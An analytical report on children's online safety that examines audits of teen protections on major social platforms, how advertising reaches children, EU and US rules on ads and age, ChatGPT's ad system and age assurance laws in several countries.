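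The comparison between ages is less reliable, because blurring makes any two ages look more alike. The split between restricted and prohibited content also depends on the category the model chose, and its main category matched the humans' in only 15 of the 52 videos that both labelled harmful. Many of the mismatches were between similar categories, such as nudity and suggestive content, which are both restricted to adults and so don't affect the split.

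An audit based only on scrolling will miss any harmful videos that search adds. If a tenth of the videos a French 13-year-old watched came from searches like these, the figures in the table would give a residual rate of 0.9 × 9.5% + 0.1 × 41.5% ≈ 12.7%, and about a third of the harmful videos would come from search.

### Strangers' messages, suggested contacts and bullying

The 64% figure cited earlier for Meta's ineffective teen safety tools comes from Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises*, which several child-safety groups published in September 2025. Arturo Béjar, a Meta whistleblower, and the research group Cybersecurity for Democracy tested 47 Instagram safety tools using accounts for a teenager, a supervising parent and a malicious user trying to reach the teenager. They rated 30 tools ineffective or no longer available. Nine reduced harm but had notable limitations, and eight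 worked as advertised. Meta called the study misleading, according to Reuters' *Instagram's teen safety features are flawed, researchers say*.

The testers worked from Meta's own list of 53 announcements, which included discontinued features such as the "Take a Break" reminder, so the 64% is not a failure rate for the tools that Instagram had at the time. It is fair to criticise the list for not telling parents which tools were gone, but withdrawing a tool is a different problem from offering one that doesn't work.

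Researchers from Northeastern University took part in both this study and the June 2026 report, so the report isn't fully independent confirmation of the study. The report, led by Laura Edelson, used accounts set up as an ordinary child, a teenager trying to get around the protections and a malicious adult. Snapchat's features failed most often (73%), followed by Instagram's (66%), YouTube's (55%) and TikTok's (50%). Northeastern University reported that none of the tools against bullying and other harmful conduct between users passed, and only one in three of the tools against compulsive use did.

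On Snapchat, an adult's test account could find a teenager by username and send messages. Once the teenager accepted the friend request, the earlier messages appeared without warning. Snapchat also recommended unknown people to teen accounts. The New York Times reproduced both findings nearly a month after the researchers had reported them to Snap, the app's owner. Snap replied that the researchers were deliberately bypassing safeguards and didn't represent typical users. But searching for a username is an ordinary use of the app, and an adult looking for children to contact would do it.

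Instagram's protection was better but incomplete. The 2025 study found that adults could easily message teenagers who did not follow them, according to the Irish Examiner's *Instagram's 'woefully ineffective' safety tools still put children at risk*. Instagram blocked such messages in the 2026 tests, so Meta may have fixed the problem. However, if the teenager wrote first, the adult could reply without restriction. Meta says this is intended, because a teenager who writes to someone wants to connect. That explanation is less convincing because Instagram also prompted teen accounts to connect with unknown men, which influences whom teenagers choose to contact.

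Some of the failures listed in the report are more debatable. Instagram advertises a prompt that asks users to reconsider a hurtful comment, but the researchers could not trigger it by posting abuse from one teen account to another. Meta said the prompt isn't meant to appear when the two users follow each other. If so, the researchers tested a situation the feature does not cover. But most classmates follow each other, so the prompt would miss much of the bullying that teenagers experience.

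### Settings that teenagers can change

Teenagers can also switch off some protections that are on by default. *Protection of minors on social media platforms* (2026), by the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), tested accounts with a stated age of 13 on Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube between March and June 2026. All five platforms restricted contact by default, but on Instagram and TikTok the account holder could change some of these restrictions. The platforms did not warn the account holder or offer to make the change temporary, although the European Commission's guidelines suggest both measures.

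By default, only approved users could follow the 13-year-old's TikTok account. The child could change that setting but not the one that allowed only friends to comment on the child's posts, so TikTok can evidently lock a setting when it chooses to. Restricted mode, which Global Witness and People vs Big Tech had switched on for their tests, was off by default, and TikTok asked for a reason when the tester turned it on in the 13-year-old's account.

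Meta says that users under 16 need a parent's permission to loosen a teen account's built-in protections, and that 97% of those aged 13 to 15 have kept them. But teens can change some settings that affect contact without permission. vzbv found that a 13-year-old could upload her phone contacts without a parent's consent, and that Instagram repeatedly asked her to. She could also let anyone she followed follow her back without her approval. Even if she had hundreds of followers she barely knew, her account would still count as private and she would still be among the 97%.

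Time limits have the same weakness. In the June 2026 tests, a teen account that reached YouTube's 60-minute limit for short videos could immediately choose to ignore it for the day. Instagram let users dismiss its break reminder at once, and TikTok made them wait five seconds, according to i24NEWS. Meta and YouTube replied that children can't dismiss limits set by their parents, but the tests did not cover those limits. In an August 2026 agreement with 52 US attorneys general, Meta promised daily limits that teenagers can't turn off and default blocks at night (Meta, 2026).

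### Meta's rebuttals and the Alice audit

Meta called the June 2026 report "fundamentally flawed" and said that the researchers had misrepresented most of the features or given no evidence of failure. It also said that teenagers with teen accounts now see less sensitive content, get less unwanted contact and spend less time on Instagram at night. This could be true even if most of the tools failed, because one effective default can do more than many prompts that teenagers ignore. But outsiders can't check these outcomes without Meta's data. Ofcom (2026), Britain's communications regulator, found that 73% of 11- to 17-year-olds had encountered harmful content online within four weeks, with little change since the new child safety duties took effect in July 2025. That survey covers many services, so it doesn't refute Meta's claim about Instagram.

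Meta's best outside evidence is an assessment it commissioned from Alice, an online safety firm formerly called ActiveFence. Alice compared the mature content on Instagram's teen accounts with that on an unnamed competitor's version for teenagers and in films rated 13+, according to Manila Bulletin (2026). The results were largely favourable, with two gaps. Help Net Security's *Meta adds stricter guardrails for teen feeds* puts the main figure at 68% less mature content under the default setting. This doesn't show how much a teenager still sees, because a 68% reduction leaves 3.2% of items if the original share was 10%, but 0.32% if it was 1%.

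Critics dispute that the audit was independent. Gordoni's *Is Instagram Actually Safe for Teens Now?* reports objections from the online safety company Bark and quotes the verdict "That's not an independent audit". Alice's *Evaluation of Instagram Teen Accounts* (2026) describes the work as part of "a collaborative effort with Meta". Meta had also fixed the two gaps before it released the results. This is normal in security testing and good for teenagers, but it means the results show the product at its best.

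A more serious limitation, as PPC Land notes, is that Alice judged content against Meta's own guidelines for teenagers. The audit can therefore show how well Instagram meets Meta's standard, but not whether that standard is strict enough. Meta's critics are not neutral either, since campaign groups helped publish both the 2025 and the 2026 study. However, a reporter could repeat several of the critics' tests with a phone and a false birth date, while nobody can repeat a comparison with an unnamed competitor. Alice also evaluated only content protections, so even a perfect result would not show how well Instagram handles strangers' messages or suggested contacts.

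### Protections that passed

The protections that did well in these tests mostly work without judging each item or relying on the child to act. Instagram makes new teen accounts private by default, which the June 2026 report counted as a success. TikTok's under-13 mode removes search and messaging, so there are no search suggestions or messages to screen. Edelson says the main lesson of her tests is to make the safest experience the default.

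A private account hides a teenager's posts from strangers, but it doesn't stop the app from recommending strangers to her, and a default setting protects only those who keep it. Removing search and messaging suits an eight-year-old but would take away much of a 16-year-old's reason for using a social network. For older teenagers, a company would probably have to keep these features and lock the settings that matter most, as TikTok does with comments. Yet researchers at the London School of Economics found in 2026 that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snapchat had moved away from protective defaults and towards parental controls and other tools that families must operate themselves.

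## Why advertising reaches children by a separate route

The ads in a child's feed come from a different system than the videos, and that system has its own reviewers, rules and labels. A service can therefore approve a nursery rhyme video for small children and still play an ad for a violent game before it.

### How an ad reaches the screen

Suppose a six-year-old is watching nursery rhymes on YouTube on a tablet signed in to her mother's account. An ad reaches her in five steps.

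1. An advertiser submits the ad, with a link to the web page behind it, the audience it wants and a bid. It also tells the platform what it is selling. If it files a gory shooting game under family games, the later steps may treat the ad as suitable for families.
2. The platform reviews the ad, mostly with software. The review can judge the ad itself correctly and still overlook what is on the linked page.
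3. The platform works out which approved ads may appear in this spot. YouTube uses a label here, "made for kids", which the uploader should set and which YouTube's software can override. If the label is missing, the account is the main evidence of the viewer's age, and this account belongs to an adult.
4. An auction picks one of the eligible ads, typically by combining each bid with an estimate of how likely the viewer is to respond. It doesn't check again whether the ad suits a child.
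5. The ad plays beside a video that a different system approved. Usually nobody has looked at the two together.

A brand can also skip all five steps by paying a video's creator directly. When a popular gamer praises a keyboard for money, the platform's ad system never handles the video, and the recommender treats it like any other post.

Small children may also distort the ad auction by tapping on ads at random. Adalytics, a company that analyses online advertising, found that popular children's channels had the most clicks or the highest click rates in some campaigns by brands that sell to adults (*Are YouTube Advertisers Inadvertently Harvesting Data From Millions of Children?*, 2023). If software counts a toddler's random taps as interest, it will send more ads to toddlers.

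People who object to ads for children may mean that the ads are unsuitable or that they are personalised. A dating app's ad on a colouring site is unsuitable even if every visitor sees it, so switching off personalisation doesn't remove it. An ad for toy trains is suitable, but it is personalised if the company chose it using data about the child, and better review of ads doesn't stop anyone from tracking the child.

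### Unsuitable ads on children's videos and websites

*Did your child get disturbed by an inappropriate advertisement on YouTube?* (Liu, Tandon and colleagues, 2022) examines the ads on 24,592 videos from 51 YouTube channels for children under six. The researchers' scripts loaded each page more than once without signing in, so only the videos indicated a young audience. Of 3,517 different video ads, the researchers judged 160 (4.5%) inappropriate, most often because they advertised games with physical violence. Only 262 (7.4%) suited small children. The other 3,095 (88%) were irrelevant to them, such as ads for web services.

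When the researchers opened the pages linked from the 1,069 ads beside the videos, they found 292 of the ads inappropriate. They had found only three inappropriate from titles and descriptions, so a reviewer who checked only the ads would have passed nearly all of them.

The study's best-known figure, that 26.9% of the videos had at least one inappropriate ad, depends mostly on the pages that sidebar ads link to. Inappropriate ads played during 5.5% of the videos. A child has to click a sidebar ad to reach the linked page, so 5.5% is closer to what a child who only watches would have seen.

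On ordinary websites the owner often leaves the choice of ads to outside companies, which have to recognise that a site is for children. Moti, Senol and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted and Troublesome*, tested how well this works. They compiled a list of 2,004 websites for children under 13 and sent an automated browser to them from five cities in April 2023. It recorded 70,303 ads on 804 of the sites. The researchers identified 1,003 improper ads on 311 sites, or almost two in five of the sites with ads:

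- 512 for weight loss
- 340 with sexual or suggestive images, 163 of them borderline
- 81 for mental health services, such as online depression tests
- 70 for dating services

These made up 1.4% of the ads, but the true share was probably higher. The researchers checked by hand only the images that software rated very likely to be "racy" and the ads whose text came closest to three search terms. They did not search for alcohol, gambling or violent games.

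They also contacted five companies about the sexual ads. One explained that the websites' operators had probably not labelled them as directed at children, and that its own detector for children's sites had then missed them. The third step in the chain had therefore failed twice. A stricter review of the ads would not have fixed that, because a dating ad may be acceptable on a site for adults.

Both studies are now old, and their percentages say little about what YouTube or these websites show today.

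### Personalised ads and the dispute over YouTube

In 2019 Google, which owns YouTube, paid $170 million to settle allegations by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and New York that it had collected children's data without their parents' consent. YouTube then promised to stop personalised ads on made-for-kids videos and to treat everyone watching them as a child. This rule would protect a six-year-old using her mother's tablet, but only if the video is labelled as made for kids.

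In 2023, Adalytics questioned whether YouTube was keeping the promise. It found ads from large brands on children's channels, including ads for subscriptions that only adults can buy. Many advertisers didn't want their ads there. One blocked new children's channels every week but kept finding more in the next report.

In a follow-up, Adalytics presented four campaigns as evidence of personalisation. Each buyer chose audience groups such as "Business Travelers" and limited the campaign to several hundred made-for-kids channels. If YouTube had switched off personalisation there, campaigns that depended on viewers' data should not have run. But they ran, and Google's reports attributed all the showings to the chosen groups. At most 2% of showings went to people Google had identified as parents, so the buyers doubted that parents watching with their children could explain the result.

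Google's *Understanding Ads Serving and Reporting on YouTube Channels* (2023) called the allegation false for two reasons. First, a made-for-kids channel can contain videos marked as not for kids, which can carry personalised ads. One nursery-rhyme channel in the test also had a Hindu devotional video with that marking. Second, Google can build some audience groups without data about the viewer. It may label a children's video as relevant to "Boating Enthusiasts" because of general patterns across related videos, and everyone who watches it gets similar ads.

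Google also ran test campaigns aimed at audience groups that do require personal data to target, such as people who have recently started a business. The ads did not appear when Google limited the campaigns to made-for-kids videos, but appeared normally when it included the other videos on the same channels.

Google has the better argument about what the four campaigns prove, because the buyers' reports listed channels and so cannot show that a personalised ad ran on any particular made-for-kids video. But Google gave only the outcomes of its own tests, without counts or lists of videos. An outside buyer could have settled whether such ads ran by targeting individual videos instead of channels.

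Google's explanation also does not account for children who let a nursery-rhyme channel play on. They may reach a video that lacks the label, and YouTube may personalise the ads on it. How often this happens depends on how carefully uploaders label their videos.

Moti and colleagues measured ad personalisation on children's websites in the same year. Of the 40,281 ads that had a page explaining why the visitor saw them, nearly all of them Google's, 73% had targeting switched on. The automated browser started each visit with no history and accepted all cookies, so the figure shows how often the ad companies permitted targeting on children's sites, not how often they matched an ad to a child's past behaviour.

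In September 2025 the FTC announced that Disney would pay $10 million to settle allegations that it had uploaded children's videos to YouTube without the made-for-kids label. According to the FTC, Disney set the label for whole channels instead of checking each video, so children's videos on its general channels were marked as not for kids, which allowed data collection and targeted ads. The settlement requires Disney to review its labels, unless YouTube starts determining the ages of all its users. Unlike the 2019 case against the platform, this one made an uploader pay for labels that the platform's ad system relied on.

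### What counts as an advertisement in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act has banned personalised advertising to minors on all online platforms since 17 February 2024. The ban applies when a platform knows with "reasonable certainty" that a user is a minor, a standard explained in the next section. It covers only promotions that someone pays the platform to show, because the Act defines an advertisement as content that a platform presents "against remuneration specifically for promoting that information".

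Suppose a cosmetics company wants a 16-year-old to see a lipstick video on TikTok. If it buys an ad from TikTok, the video is an advertisement and TikTok is not allowed to use her interests to select it. If the company pays an influencer to make the video, TikTok receives nothing for showing it, so the ban doesn't apply. The recommender can show it to her because she likes make-up videos. The same is true if the company posts the video on its own account.

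TikTok must give creators a way to declare such payments, but the Act doesn't directly require it to find those who don't declare them. Other EU laws prohibit hidden marketing and direct appeals to children to buy things. None of these laws specifically requires platforms to prevent personalised delivery, according to Solarova and colleagues. They point out that an older EU directive defines advertising by its commercial purpose, which would cover all three versions of the lipstick video.

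### The 2026 audit of ads on TikTok

Researchers used the paired TikTok accounts described in the first section to test how this definition works in practice. TikTok showed the three minors and three adults 7,095 videos over ten days, and 1,346 of them had commercial content. The researchers sorted these into formal ads, which advertisers buy from TikTok (543), promotions that the creator had labelled (52) and promotions with no label (751).

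To measure personalisation, they calculated a "profiling effect", which is the share of an account's ads that match its interest, minus the share on that topic among ads shown to accounts in the same age group with other interests. For example, 41 of the 44 promotions (93%) shown to the minor interested in gaming were about gaming, compared with none of the 193 shown to the other two minors, so the effect was 93 percentage points. The table combines labelled and unlabelled promotions.

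| Interest and age | Formal ads | Profiling effect, formal ads (points) | Promotions | Profiling effect, promotions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty, 16 | 21 | −24 | 148 | +86 |
| Beauty, 21 | 6 | +16 | 240 | +60 |
| Fitness, 17 | 0 | none shown | 45 | +84 |
| Fitness, 20 | 301 | +10 | 233 | +67 |
| Gaming, 16 | 7 | +33 | 44 | +93 |
| Gaming, 21 | 208 | +14 | 93 | +87 |

Commercial content made up 11% of the minors' videos and 23% of the adults'. Most of the difference came from formal ads, which were 1.2% of the minors' videos and 11% of the adults'. Promotions were almost as common for minors (9.9%) as for adults (12%). The ban did not cover these promotions, which made up 89% of the commercial videos the minors saw, and only 14 of the 237 had a label.

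Solarova and colleagues conclude that TikTok complies with the ban on profiling minors for formal ads, but that promotions shown to minors are profiled 5 to 8 times more strongly than adults' formal ads. That ratio compares different age groups and different kinds of content at once. Adults' promotions were also strongly profiled, at 60 to 87 points against 84 to 93 for minors, so most of the gap is between promotions and formal ads. The ratio is therefore not evidence that TikTok profiles minors several times more than adults.

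TikTok may also match promotions to minors' interests only as a by-product of ordinary recommendation. The test accounts watched, liked and saved videos about their assigned interest and skipped the rest. A recommender would respond by filling the gaming account's feed with gaming videos, including promotions. The published results give no topics for the non-commercial videos, so they can't show whether TikTok matches promotions to minors' interests more closely than it matches other videos. This matters little to a 16-year-old who sees one beauty promotion after another, but it affects what a law could require.

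The audit found no consistent profiling in minors' formal ads, but it could easily have missed some because the minors saw only 28 such ads, and the fitness account saw none. Three of the gaming account's seven formal ads were about gaming, compared with two of 21 for the other minors. The paper marks this difference as statistically significant but adds that the numbers are too small to rely on. An exact test, which suits such small counts better, puts the probability of a difference this large arising by chance alone at about 8%.

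Three pairs are also too few to say how many formal ads minors usually get. The totals of 28 for minors and 515 for adults look decisive, but in the beauty pair the minor got more than the adult. The profiling of promotions is more secure, since it was very large for all six accounts, although giving each account a single interest probably inflated it. (The audit also covered only TikTok's desktop website.)

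Solarova and colleagues want EU law to define advertising by its purpose, make platforms correct missing labels, and extend the ban on profiling minors to promotions. They argue that platforms can manage the labelling, because the researchers' own fairly small model identified the type of ad correctly in about 90% of the videos they checked. The extended ban would be hard to apply. TikTok's feed selects videos by interest, so TikTok would have to leave promotions out of minors' feeds or choose them another way. A detector that is wrong one time in ten would also remove many honest, unpaid reviews.

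### How ads in ChatGPT work

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan. By August it had launched them in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026). The ads are labelled and appear below answers. OpenAI says the ads run on separate systems from the model and don't influence its answers.

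ChatGPT matches ads to the conversation, much as YouTube matches them to a video's topic. Someone asking about recipes may see an ad for meal kits. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* explains that the system compares the current conversation with the ad's text, its linked page and the advertiser's targeting choices. If the user allows personalisation, the system can also draw on past chats, saved memories and earlier reactions to ads. When several ads fit, it ranks them partly by relevance and the advertisers' bids. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

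OpenAI doesn't show ads to accounts it has identified as belonging to under-18s. It identifies them from age information in the account and, "where available", from a model that predicts age using signals such as usage patterns and general conversation topics (a later section covers the model's errors). Where the model is not available, OpenAI is unlikely to recognise a teenager who entered an adult's birth date.

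If OpenAI mistakes a 15-year-old for an adult, she loses two protections. She gets the adult version's answers, and she also gets ads because the ad system relies on the same age category. On YouTube, by contrast, a made-for-kids label limits personalised ads even if the account has the wrong age.

Fewer minors would lose both protections with separate checks than with a single shared one. If two independent checks each missed 10% of minors, 1% would lose both protections and 19% would lose at least one. With a shared check that missed 10%, fewer minors would lose any protection, but all of those missed would lose both.

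A missed minor on ChatGPT still has the protections that apply to every user. OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), updated in November, bar ads for alcohol, gambling, dating apps and diet pills. They also keep ads out of conversations about self-harm, grief or emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Software reviews both the ad and the page it links to, and an ad whose page it can't review may not run. On paper, this addresses the weakness Liu and colleagues found in YouTube's sidebar ads. If the rules work, she should see milder ads than those on the children's websites of 2023.

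But OpenAI wrote these rules for an audience of adults. Approved US advertisers may promote credit cards, personal loans and minimally invasive cosmetic procedures. The rules allow ads for R-rated films if neither the ad nor the linked page is explicit. These ads are fine for adults, but the ones for cosmetic procedures are a poor match for a 15-year-old who is worried about her face.

OpenAI has also loosened its rules on where ads may appear. In April 2026 it stopped blocking ads by default in conversations that involve medical, legal or financial advice, though it still excludes sensitive personal ones. A later test by the marketing software company SE Ranking, reported by Search Engine Journal, found ads on 28.69% of commercial prompts about healthcare. Those were shopping-type questions, so ads are probably much rarer in health conversations overall.

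When people use ChatGPT without logging in, OpenAI has no account from which to determine their age. The February ad test excluded these users, but an OpenAI spokesperson said the next round would include them, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. OpenAI's current rule limits them to ads "appropriate for all audiences" and reserves ads with mature content for eligible logged-in users. This is a sensible precaution when OpenAI doesn't know anyone's age, but a 13-year-old who sees no ads in her own account may still see some after logging out.

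OpenAI earns no advertising money from accounts in its under-18 group, so it has a financial reason not to place too many people there. There is no evidence that this has influenced its age prediction, but outside checks would be valuable because the same company sets the cut-off and sells the ads.

### Ads in other assistants and the first outside tests

*Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compared companies' official positions on ads in their AI products as of May 2026. By default, Google included ads in AI Overviews, the AI summaries in its search engine. Microsoft showed paid ads separately from its answers. Anthropic had said that Claude would stay free of ads and that its answers would contain no product placements the user hadn't asked for.

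Perplexity let users view product cards and buy directly. Under a definition like the EU's, such a card would count as an advertisement only if someone paid Perplexity to promote it. An assistant could therefore reproduce TikTok's gap by recommending products for commercial reasons without selling the placement as an ad.

The first detailed outside study of ChatGPT's ads appeared on 5 August 2026. Emma Lurie and three colleagues created 91 simulated accounts and found that lower-income users were more likely to see ads and that consumer goods dominated the ads, according to Communicate's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Neither finding shows whether ChatGPT succeeds in excluding minors from ads. The most useful test would use accounts with adult birth dates and conversations that are plainly a teenager's.

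The Capitol Forum, a US news service, told DeepAI's free chatbot, a smaller service, that the user was 12 and gave it details about health, religion and immigration status. The Capitol Forum found that the ads targeted users who identified themselves as children, and also targeted those sensitive characteristics. Telling the chatbot the user's age did not stop the targeting.

Before the ads started, US Senator Ed Markey wrote to OpenAI to ask how it would protect users from manipulation, given the emotional connection that people can form with a chatbot. In June 2026 a coalition of state attorneys general was investigating the company, and New York had issued a subpoena for records on advertising, user data and protections for minors, according to HNGN's *A coalition of state attorneys general is investigating OpenAI over ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI said it was cooperating. Its records, unlike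 test accounts, could reveal how many ads it had shown on accounts that it later identified as belonging to minors.

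## Declared ages and when the law says a company knows a user is a minor

Most of the protections described so far, including ChatGPT's rule against showing ads to under-18s, work only if the service has recorded the right age category. That category usually starts from a birth date that someone typed at sign-up. This method costs the company almost nothing, but a child can easily enter a false date. *AB 1856* (2026), an analysis from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, says the method "provides no real verification".

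Many children lie about their age. In the survey cited in the first section, nearly two thirds of those under 13 used social media despite the minimum age of 13. Ofcom research from 2022 found that 32% of British 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had at least one that gave their age as 18 or over. If the birth date were the only age signal, a service could miss up to about a third of such children. The Ofcom figure is four years old, and platforms have added other checks since.

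Some of these adult profiles probably belong to minors who claimed only to be old enough to open an account. A ten-year-old who says she is 13 will turn 18 in the platform's records when she is 15, and will lose the youth mode three years early.

Even a truthful birth date gives only the age of the account's owner, who may not be the person using the device. According to a background paper by the California State Assembly, 60% of parents with a child under 12 say the child uses a smartphone, most often the parent's own. A six-year-old who opens a chatbot on her father's phone is placed in his age category. When people use a service without logging in, the service has no birth date for them.

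### Borrowed and rented identities in China

China has tried to prevent invented birth dates with real-name registration, which ties an account to an official identity. A child can no longer make up an age, but can still use a real adult's identity. Chongqing Morning Post's *谁解除了网络未成年人模式* (2025) collected several cases of this.

One child logged in to a shooting game through a messaging account that was already in youth mode, so the game applied its limits for minors. But the game also let the child register again with a grandmother's identity card, which removed the limits, and the child spent 1,374 yuan. When the family asked for a refund, the game's customer service refused because its system had detected an adult login, so the same wrong age category that removed the limits was also used against the family.

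In another case, a nine-year-old in Nantong spent 4,769 yuan in a game that ran inside the payment app Alipay. The game had no login of its own, so the child entered through a parent's account with one tap and no face scan or other check.

Other children rent an adult's account. Prices started at 5 yuan (less than one US dollar) an hour, and several sellers told the reporter that no face scan would normally appear. Another seller asked 88 yuan to replace the identity registered to an account, which required a new face scan. These are individual complaints and sellers' promises, so they don't show how common the practice is. But they do show a weakness in real-name registration, which confirms that an adult with the registered name exists but not that the adult is using the account now. A face scan at each login would be a better check, but it would mean scanning every user repeatedly.

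### Four legal tests of knowledge

The law affects how hard a company looks for children who have given a false age, such as a 12-year-old who typed a birth date that would make her 19.

Under the US Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA), a service directed at children needs a parent's consent to collect data from under-13s. A service for a general audience needs consent only if it has "actual knowledge" that a particular user is under 13. According to Federal Trade Commission guidance, such a service can generally rely on the age that users enter and needn't investigate. If a 12-year-old enters an age of 13 or over, the company has no duties to her under COPPA until it learns her real age, for example because her mother writes in.

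The EU's Digital Services Act bans ads based on profiling when a platform is "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. The Act doesn't define how much evidence makes a belief reasonably certain. Under the Act, platforms also don't have to process additional personal data to find out whether someone is a minor. A platform can read this as permission to check nothing beyond the birth date a user types in.

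*Beyond the Checkbox* examined the first official audits under the Act, which covered August 2023 to June 2024, and found that Meta's auditors had defined "reasonable certainty" as the user's stated age. Meta passed easily under this definition because it showed no ads to users it had identified as minors. The audit did not test what happened to children who had entered an adult's birth date.

EY also audited YouTube, where it considered "various data sources and inputs" instead of relying on stated age alone. KPMG, TikTok's auditor, gave no opinion on the company's general duty to protect minors because the European Commission was already investigating the company. Across the audits, TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted it couldn't check something, while YouTube and Meta received positive conclusions based on thin evidence.

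Meta's definition would be harder to defend today. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the Act's broader duty to protect minors, in which it rejected self-declaration as a method of age assurance. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission uses them when judging whether a platform complies.

Britain's Online Safety Act imposes duties on a service even when the company doesn't know a user's age. The service must assess whether children are likely to use it, and it may conclude that children can't get in only if it uses "highly effective" age assurance to keep them out. Under the Act, a self-declared age alone counts as neither age verification nor age estimation. Services that allow pornography or content promoting suicide, self-harm or eating disorders must use effective checks to keep children away from it. A company therefore breaks the law if it lets a 12-year-old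 see pornography because she typed an adult's birth date, even if it believed her.

Australia requires the social media platforms covered by its minimum-age law to take "reasonable steps" to stop under-16s from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, does not accept a typed birth date alone as a reasonable step. Platforms that ask for a government identity document must also offer another way to prove age.

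### The case for and against a duty to look

A test based on actual knowledge can reward a company for not finding out how old its users are. If the company builds a model that estimates users' ages, and the model works, it will learn that many of its users are children and will owe duties to each of them. If it never builds the model, those duties don't arise. A company that cares about children may build it anyway, but it will bear costs that a less careful competitor avoids.

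A duty to check users' ages removes this advantage, but it affects far more adults than children because the company has to check everyone to find the minors. If a service has nine million adult users and one million minors, it has to check all ten million. If the check wrongly flags 5% of the adults, 450,000 of them then have to prove their age or accept the youth mode.

The digital rights group EFF warns that pressure to determine ages could lead to more identity checks, face scans and data that thieves could steal, and could make it harder for adults and young people to reach lawful speech. California's committee analysts, who support stronger rules, acknowledge that sending identity documents to dozens of platforms creates security risks and that many adolescents have no suitable document.

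A company can look for minors without asking every user for a passport. It can start with information it already has, such as a school year mentioned in a profile, and ask for proof only when that information conflicts with the stated age. This still involves examining everyone, and some people will object to that more than to being asked openly for proof. A company that already studies its users' behaviour to sell ads has the weakest excuse for not knowing which users are minors, because it could look for them without collecting much new data.

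### Age signals from phones and app stores

Apple, Google and several US states are moving part of age checking from individual apps to the phone or app store. A parent or the app store establishes the user's age once, and each app then requests an age range from the phone or the store, so it doesn't need to receive a birth date or an identity document.

Apple's system gives apps one of four age ranges: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, and 18 or over. According to MacRumors' *iOS 26.2 Adds APIs for Texas App Store Parental Consent Law* (2025), an app can also receive the method used to establish the age, such as a credit card or a government document. Many ages are still only typed in, and PPC Land's *Declared Age Range* points out that a 14-year-old who claims to be 18 produces the same kind of answer as a verified adult. The difference appears only in a separate field, so an app that reads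 the range and ignores that field gains little over asking for an age on its own sign-up form.

Google's system has a similar field. Google's *Use Play Age Signals API (beta)* explains that a parent vouches for the child's age on supervised accounts. Adults in some places can verify their age with a digital identity document. For Brazil, where Google began sending signals in March 2026, the documentation lists only "declared", "unknown" or no value, so an app there that receives an age from Google is still relying on what someone declared.

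An app may also receive no answer. Since July 2026, Google's *Play Age Signals release notes* have told developers to use a prompt that asks the user to share an age range. Apple's documentation says that users in some regulated regions can't refuse to share theirs. But in *Age assurance in Texas*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a developer reports that some Texas users could still refuse. Without an answer, the app has to rely on its own evidence, which may be a birth date the user typed.

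Older devices and accounts leave another gap. Apple's system needs the 2025 version of its operating software or later, and it covers apps but not websites in a phone's browser. A chatbot therefore gets no age signal from Apple when a teenager opens it in a browser on an old phone.

### The Texas and California laws

Texas and California both require age signals but differ on who should vouch for a user's age. *FAQ Digital Age Assurance Act* (2025), a legal briefing, describes California's law as a compromise that reportedly won support from large technology companies that had opposed the stricter laws in Texas and Utah.

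| | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enforceable during an appeal | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| Source of the age | The app store checks it | A parent or adult user states it during device set-up |
| Parent's consent | Needed for downloads and purchases | Not required by this law |
| Older accounts and devices | Google's signals cover accounts created after 28 May 2026; Apple's rules cover new accounts | Owners must be able to add an age by July 2027 |

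California's law mainly changes who states a user's age and when, and doesn't require anyone to check it. A parent who sets up a new phone for an 11-year-old has little reason to lie, while the child who opens a social media account later has a good reason to, because a false age gets them an account. If parents enter the right ages, each app gets better information than it could get by asking the child.

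A false age entered when setting up a phone also reaches more apps than one entered on a single app's sign-up form. Teenagers use an average of 40 apps, according to a study that the California State Assembly quotes. A 14-year-old who sets up her own phone as an adult will send the same false age to all of them, though she might have told some of them the truth if each had asked her separately.

Under the law's strongest provision, an app developer that receives a signal counts as having actual knowledge of the user's age range, even if it deliberately ignores the signal. GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026) reproduces the final text, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026. Developers must request the signal when someone downloads and opens the app, so they can't avoid this knowledge by not asking. A violation can cost up to $2,500 per affected child, or $7,500 if it was intentional.

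But the same rule can protect a company that receives a wrong signal. If the phone's signal indicates an adult, the developer may generally treat the user as an adult, and a developer that tries in good faith to comply is not liable if the signal is wrong. The exception is when the developer has "clear and convincing" internal information that the user's age is different. The text gives examples, such as an age that a parent entered for a child's profile, but does not specify whether a chat can provide such information. A user's statement to a chatbot that she is in seventh grade is fairly strong evidence, much stronger than a model's estimate that she is 70% likely to be a minor. A court may have to decide what evidence counts as clear and convincing.

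The law mostly doesn't cover shared devices. The age signal describes the device's main user, and the law creates no liability when someone else uses it. This is reasonable for the developer, which can't see who is using the device, but it means that a six-year-old using her father's phone has an adult's age signal.

The law covers software applications, not the web as a whole. An earlier draft would have required browsers to pass the age signal to some websites, but lawmakers dropped that part. If a developer learns a user's age through its app, that knowledge also applies to the user's account on its website. A teenager who has installed a chatbot's app should therefore get the teen version when she logs in on the website too, but the developer may receive no signal for a teenager who has only used the website.

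Opponents of the Texas law have lost twice in 2026, though neither decision is final. A technology trade association and a student group sued separately in October 2025, and a federal judge blocked the law that December, before it could take effect. On 4 June, the Fifth Circuit's order in *Students Engaged in Advancing Texas v. Paxton* (2026) let Texas enforce the law while the appeal continues. ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026) reports that Justice Samuel Alito refused on 6 July to reverse that order.

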